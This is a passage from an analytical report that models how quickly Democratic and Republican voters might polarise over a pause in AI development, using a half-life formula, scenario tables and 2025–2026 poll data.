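- Which policy tool they propose. Legislators found it easier to agree on "soft" measures than on stronger regulation. A compulsory halt is about as strong as a measure can be.
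- Who takes part. In the early debates, legislators of both parties deferred to academics and other experts without obvious party ties. In September 2026 the best-known voices for slowing down were company executives, and Trump attacked one of them by name.
- Which existing area of policy the issue joins. AI became more partisan as it got tied to subjects on which the parties already had settled positions.

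The last of these is the least settled for a pause. Legislators and lobbyists who wanted an AI law to pass would look for a policy area where the parties weren't already fighting, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". Supporters of a pause could present it as a national security measure, as was done with the testing plan in ARI's poll, or as protection for workers, which similar shares of both parties call a high priority. Opponents could present it as another business regulation or as an advantage for China.

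Voters' views of AI have not always lined up with party as they do now. Jacobson and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in which Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did, and party made no significant difference to how important people thought it was to govern the technology. Seven years later, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to think AI is developing too fast. This reversal would be odd if either party's values led naturally to one view of AI, and it suggests that many voters' opinions could still change.

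## Estimating how fast worry about AI would sort by party

Earlier party splits and polls from 2026 allow a rough forecast of how fast voters would divide over AI if their leaders took clear and opposite sides. The estimate below is original to this report, and several of its inputs are guesses.

### A formula for the party gap

Let G(t) be the party gap t years after the leaders split:

G(t) = L − (L − G₀) × 2^(−t/h)

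G₀ is the gap on the day of the split, L is the level at which the gap settles, and h is the time the gap takes to move halfway from G₀ to L. The best available figure for G₀ is today's gap of 22 points. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the September poll thought AI was developing too fast. Nobody can observe L in advance, so these examples assume it is 60 points.

The gap then has 38 points left to grow. If h is six months, that remaining distance halves twice in a year, to 9.5 points, and the gap reaches about 50 points.

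| Time after the split | h = 6 months | h = 2 years | h = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 41 | 28 | 25 |
| 1 year | 50 | 33 | 27 |
| 2 years | 58 | 41 | 31 |
| 4 years | 60 | 50 | 38 |

The curve flattens because each Republican who turns against slowing AI leaves fewer voters to persuade. If the same fraction of the remaining persuadable voters moves each year, fewer people move than the year before. With h at two years, the gap grows by 11 points in the first year, 8 in the second and between 5 and 6 in the third. L stays below 100 because some people permanently disagree with their party and others never learn where it stands.

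Some voters adopt their party's position faster than others, but the formula treats them all as equally quick. Suppose half of the 38 points come from attentive voters with an h of three months, and the other half from inattentive voters with an h of four years. The gap would reach 43 points after one year but only about 46 after two, so a fast start would be a poor guide to later growth.

Abortion doesn't fit the curve, because the gap between the parties grew faster after 2016 than in the decades before. The formula suits issues on which voters get a clear cue within a short period. It would fail if the parties drifted apart over AI as slowly as they did over abortion.

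### What earlier splits imply for h and L

Two polls can't determine both h and L, because a quick approach to a low level looks much like the start of a slow approach to a high one. The table gives h for four earlier cases under two assumptions about L, without distinguishing which party was on which side.

| Case | Change in the gap | h if L is 40 | h if L is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 as a major threat | 26 to 39 in 4 months | 1 month | 6 months |
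| Free trade agreements | 5 to 31 in 2 years | 1 year | 2 years |
| Favourable view of Putin | 3 to 22 in 2 years | 2 years | 3½ years |
| Effects of global warming | 5 to 34 in 10 years | 4 years | 9 years |

An L of 60 is high by historical standards. The gap on whether humans are causing climate change is 54 points, and among the questions in the earlier cases, only the one on the "pro-choice" label has passed 60. However, questions about AI can already produce a gap that large if they name the leaders. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump on AI regulation, and 73% of Democrats said yes, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. Setting L at 60 therefore means assuming that most people would come to answer a question about the speed of AI as if it were a question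 about Trump.

How much L matters depends on h. These are the gaps after one year, starting from 22 points:

| | h = 6 months | h = 2 years | h = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 40 | 36 | 27 | 24 |
| L = 60 | 50 | 33 | 27 |
| L = 75 | 62 | 38 | 29 |

A large mistake about L changes the one-year forecast by only 5 points if opinion moves slowly, but by 26 points if it moves quickly.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Democrats went from 11 points more confident than Republicans to 12 points less, a shift of 23 points in about 20 months. That is roughly 14 points a year, close to the rate for free trade. The researchers used an online panel that people join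 by choice, so the levels are less reliable than the change.

The shift was slower on a question about concern. Figures in Anderson and Bishop (2025), *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, imply that the gap went from minus 13 points in 2023 to plus 1 in June 2025, or about 7 points a year. With L at 60, h would have to be about one and a half years for today's gap to change by 14 points in the first year, and about three and a half years for it to change by 7.

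Both shifts happened before the leaders disagreed openly about a slowdown, so a clear split between them could produce faster shifts. But attitudes towards AI can divide by party while policy views don't. In the Rutgers survey that found the reversal in confidence, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated.

### Why a pause needs its own starting gap

The 22-point gap comes from a question about the pace of AI development. A person can think AI is moving too fast and still prefer safety testing, a tax or a treaty over a halt. The party gap varies widely from policy to policy.

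The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a survey by the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, on whether the government should formally review the most advanced models before their wide release. The table compares this survey with others from 2026, including a second YouGov (2026) poll on the pace of AI, taken three weeks after the May poll that found a 9-point gap.

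| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
| Government should review advanced models before release (Miami Herald) | 76% | 64% | 12 points |
| AI should be strictly regulated (Rutgers) | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov) | 71% | 66% | 5 points |

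The gaps in the first and third rows differ by 19 points, even though the two rows sound like the same opinion. Saying that the government has done too little also criticizes the people running it, which Republicans may be reluctant to do while Trump is president.

Democrats and Republicans would probably start further apart on a pause by international agreement than on a review of new models. In May, Fox News found that six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted the United States to act alone. That implies a gap of about 20 points on international coordination alone, even without a pause.

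*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which uses surveys from 2022 and 2023, also found that Democratic and Republican local officials disagreed more about regulating AI than about its likely effects. By the 2023 survey, a majority of the Republicans supported government regulation, so the disagreement may have been shrinking.

The starting gap matters most if sorting is slow. With L at 60 and h at five years, a gap of 10 points at the start of a pause would grow to between 16 and 17 after a year, and a gap of 22 would grow to 27. With h at six months, the same two gaps would grow to about 47 and 50, only 3 points apart.

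### How the answer changes with what leaders do

The table applies the formula to three situations. Each starts at 22 points, and the values of h and L are judgements based on the earlier cases.

| Situation | h | L | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties' leaders united and opposed | 1 year | 60 | 41 | 50 |
| Democrats united, Republicans divided | 2 years | 45 | 29 | 34 |
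| Leaders united and opposed, then a serious accident after 1 year | 1 year | 60 | 41, falling to 27 | 44 |

**If the parties take opposite sides and each is united**, h should be shorter than it was for free trade, which gives about two years at this level of L. The cues on trade were mixed, because many Republicans in Congress disagreed with Trump and Hillary Clinton also opposed the main agreement. Clear cues from both parties should work faster, so one year seems reasonable. Opinion on Covid-19 divided faster still, but nobody had an opinion of the virus to begin with.

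In Zaller's model, the people who follow politics most closely and feel most loyal to their party would move first. These would be attentive Trump supporters among Republicans who now think AI is moving too fast, and attentive loyalists among Democrats who had seen no need for a slowdown. Less attentive loyalists would follow as they heard the message repeated, and independents who only lean towards a party would come last. This order may not hold, because in the Danish welfare reversals supporters moved about equally and almost at once.

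**Republicans divided.** An L of 45 is somewhat above the gaps reached on trade (31 points) and climate change (34 points) while Republican leaders still disagreed. Attentive, loyal Democrats would again change their views early, since they would hear only one message from their side. Among Republicans, the order in which people changed their views would depend on which leader they had heard.

Trump gets much more attention than any Republican critic, so Republicans who follow politics moderately would mostly hear him, and some would turn against a slowdown. The most attentive would also know about the critics, so any who had doubts about technology companies could keep those doubts without feeling disloyal. Moderately and highly attentive Republicans with the same worries might therefore move in opposite directions, as liberals did early in the Vietnam War. Republicans most loyal to Trump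 personally would move towards his position first.

This forecast could easily be too low. In Agadjanian's experiment, opposition from Republicans in Congress barely reduced Trump's influence. If division among Republicans did not change where the gap settled, L would stay at 60 and the gap would be 33 points after one year and 41 after two.

**An accident after the split.** An event that persuades the same share of doubters in both parties always shrinks the gap between the parties by that share. Suppose that a year after united leaders split, 85% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. If a serious accident then persuades a third of those who disagree in each party, the Democratic figure rises to 90% and the Republican one to about 63%, and the gap falls from 41 points to 27.

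If the leaders kept their positions, the gap would start to grow again. A year later it would be about 44 points, compared with 50 without the accident. The share of voters worried about AI's pace could still be higher than before the accident.

People with weak party ties and little interest in politics would probably be the first to change their views after the accident. They would have few existing opinions to outweigh the news, and coverage of a disaster would reach them without a party label. Loyal partisans who follow politics closely would be the first to change back, once their leaders had explained what the accident meant.

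The accident would probably persuade a smaller share of doubtful Republicans than of doubtful Democrats. As people died of Covid-19, voters in both parties grew more worried, but the gap between them widened. If the accident persuaded only a sixth of doubtful Republicans, the gap would fall to 37 points instead of 27. The effect would also depend heavily on the cause. A disaster involving a Chinese system could strengthen the argument for staying ahead of China, while one at an American company would be harder for Trump to blame on somebody else. Trump could also change his position, which would lower L.

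### Reasons to expect fast sorting

Republicans have one dominant leader, and their opinions on trade and Putin moved within two years of Trump taking up those subjects. Attitudes to AI companies have begun to move in a similar way. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score in an annual poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Trump's embrace of the industry may have reassured some Republicans. Anthropic had angered the administration by refusing to lift safeguards on its technology, but its gap was still only 1 point, so Republicans hadn't turned against the company just because of that dispute.

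Few people seem to have firm opinions about how politicians should handle AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 16% of voters had no opinion about which party would do a better job on AI, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues in the poll. Levendusky said of the Annenberg survey that the public was waiting to see what politicians would do.

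People also know little about the technology. When researchers asked people to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, according to Rutgers. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Voters who know this little have little basis for judging a leader's claim about what a pause would do. Experiments suggest that facts about the policy itself, as distinct from facts about AI, do the most to weaken the influence of party cues.

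The argument about China gives Republicans a reason to oppose a pause, and it fits what many of them already believe. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to call competing with countries like China highly important.

Politicians could also build on voters' beliefs about who gains from AI. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 people in the United States and Canada by Sophie Borwein and colleagues. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups by whether they expected AI to help or replace workers and how they expected it to affect prices and products. People who saw a threat preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, including bans on some systems, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt. These beliefs already lined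 up with political preferences, which would make it easier for a politician to associate an AI pause with one side. A single survey can't show whether people had learned the beliefs from politicians.

### Reasons to expect slow sorting

Worry about AI is already widespread, and it grew among Republicans while Trump was promoting AI. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group. Over the same year, the share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. If Republicans were simply adopting Trump's enthusiasm for AI, their trust should have risen.

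That trend conflicts with the Rutgers finding that Republicans gained confidence in AI. The Rutgers comparison starts in late 2024, so Republicans' confidence may have risen after Trump's election and fallen again in 2026. The questions also differ, since one is about businesses and the other is about AI acting in the public interest.

Voters can judge some effects of AI from their own lives. In the Annenberg survey, 41% of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Data centers are even easier to see. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites exit polls in which 56% of voters called data centers a major factor in their vote for Congress.

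But even worry about one's own job differs by party. Half of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of Republicans. Part of this gap may reflect the jobs people do, because *The Politics of AI* (2026) found that Democrats work in occupations more exposed to AI. In early 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for education. People in similar jobs therefore seem to have similar experience of AI whichever party they support, and that experience should do more to keep the parties' views similar than to divide them. It is less directly relevant to views on a pause, because nobody has experienced a pause's effects.

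Republican leaders are also divided, and the division has grown since the midterms. On 11 November Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support a nationwide moratorium on data centers, according to Mathis. The Trump administration told Utah Republicans that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, and Dean Ball, who led the writing of the administration's AI plan, said Republican voters mostly did not accept that having no regulation was best (*Poll*).

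Some of Trump's voters may prefer the critics' message. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that his voters in Republican states are more supportive of candidates who would regulate AI companies. Voters in the survey also agreed more with statements by Hawley and Pope Leo XIV than with one by Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI. But Andreessen is a much weaker cue for Republicans than Trump is, so the comparison can't show how they would respond if Hawley and Trump disagreed.

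Finally, the heads of AI companies have asked for a slowdown, against their companies' short-term interest. That makes it harder to dismiss the idea as a Democratic attack on business. But Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, so the executives' influence may be limited. Jacobson and colleagues also warn that technology executives can provoke opposition from one party in a way that academics usually don't. Executives may therefore slow the sorting only as long as Republicans don't see them as allies of the Democrats.

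Distrust of politicians could also slow sorting by party, unless people follow their leaders out of loyalty. Only about half of the people in each party told AP-NORC that their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and about three in ten said neither was.

Voters would probably sort by party faster on a pause than on worry about AI, because a pause is a new idea that a leader can accept or reject in a sentence, while people have already formed their worries from several sources. A forecast of a 41-point gap after a year is therefore more plausible for views on a pause than for views on whether AI is dangerous, even though the starting figure comes from a question about pace.

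Sorting would also be slower if it depended on people changing party. Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that in the decades after 1970, leaders made the choice between the parties clear enough for voters with consistent views to pick the one that suited them, rather than changing voters' positions. If sorting over AI worked that way, most people would first need a settled view of AI and then a reason to leave their party. Over abortion, only about one in ten of those who disagreed with their party left it in fifteen years. An h of five years or more would then be more likely than an h of one year.

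### What a wider gap does to total support

A wider gap between the parties doesn't necessarily lower total support, as in the imaginary electorate of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. If the parties are the same size, today's 76% and 54% average 65%, and so would 90% and 40%.

The result is different if only Republicans move. With Democrats still at 76%, a 50-point gap puts Republicans at 26% and average support at 51%. Every 2 points added to the gap lowers the average by 1 point, so the majority disappears once the gap passes 52 points. Democrats alone couldn't produce a 50-point gap, because even if all of them agreed, Republicans at 54% would be only 46 points behind.

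| Who moves | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76% | 54% | 22 points | 65% |
| Both | 90% | 40% | 50 points | 65% |
| Only Republicans | 76% | 26% | 50 points | 51% |
| Only Democrats | 100% | 54% | 46 points | 77% |

Past cases follow no single pattern. Democrats moved most on abortion and in the early debate over global warming, while both parties moved on trade. Democrats have less room than Republicans to move on the pace of AI, so a large gap would have to come mainly from Republicans becoming less supportive of slowing it, which would probably reduce total support. If a pause started with less Democratic support, both parties would have more room to move.

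### Early signs of sorting

The most useful measurement would come from one pollster asking about a pause every month or two, with the same wording and no politician named, and reporting the answers by party. Two polls of about 2,600 adults each can reliably detect a change of about 8 points in the gap. If the gap starts at 22 points and L is 60, it would grow by 8 points in two months if h is six months, four months if h is one year, eight months if h is two years, and about 20 months if h is five years.

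Other measurements could reveal cue-taking before the overall gap had changed much:

- The share of each party's voters who know where its leaders stand. In *Trump and AI*, only 42% of Republicans said that Trump put innovation first, so this figure should rise before their opinions change.
- The gap among people who follow politics closely, compared with the gap among everybody else. Zaller's model implies that it should widen first among the attentive.
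- The difference between MAGA supporters and other Republicans, which should grow if Trump is the source of the movement.
- The share who answer "not sure", by party, which should fall as undecided voters choose their party's side.
- The gap on strict regulation in the next Rutgers survey. It was 5 points in the summer of 2026, so a jump to 15 or 20 would mean that sorting had spread from attitudes to policy.

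A panel survey that began before the Democrats took a clear position would be better than any of these, because it could distinguish people who changed their views from people who changed parties. Pollsters could also tell a random half of each sample where the leaders stand. If voters were learning the positions from the news, the gap between the parties should grow over time among those who were told nothing, and telling people should have less effect.

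The forecast for united leaders is that the gap in worry between the parties will grow by 19 points. It would be wrong if the gap grew by less than 5 points after both parties had held clear and opposite positions for a year and most of their voters knew it. One poll before the split and one after it would be too imprecise to test this, with a margin of error of about 8 points. Averaging four similar polls before the split and four after it would cut the margin to about 4 points.

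Even if the gap grew as much as predicted, the way it grew could be evidence against the explanation behind the estimate. If it widened just as much among Republicans who didn't know Trump's position as among those who did, something other than his cue would be changing their views. If it grew more in the second year than in the first, the timing wouldn't fit the explanation, and the division over AI would look more like the one over abortion.
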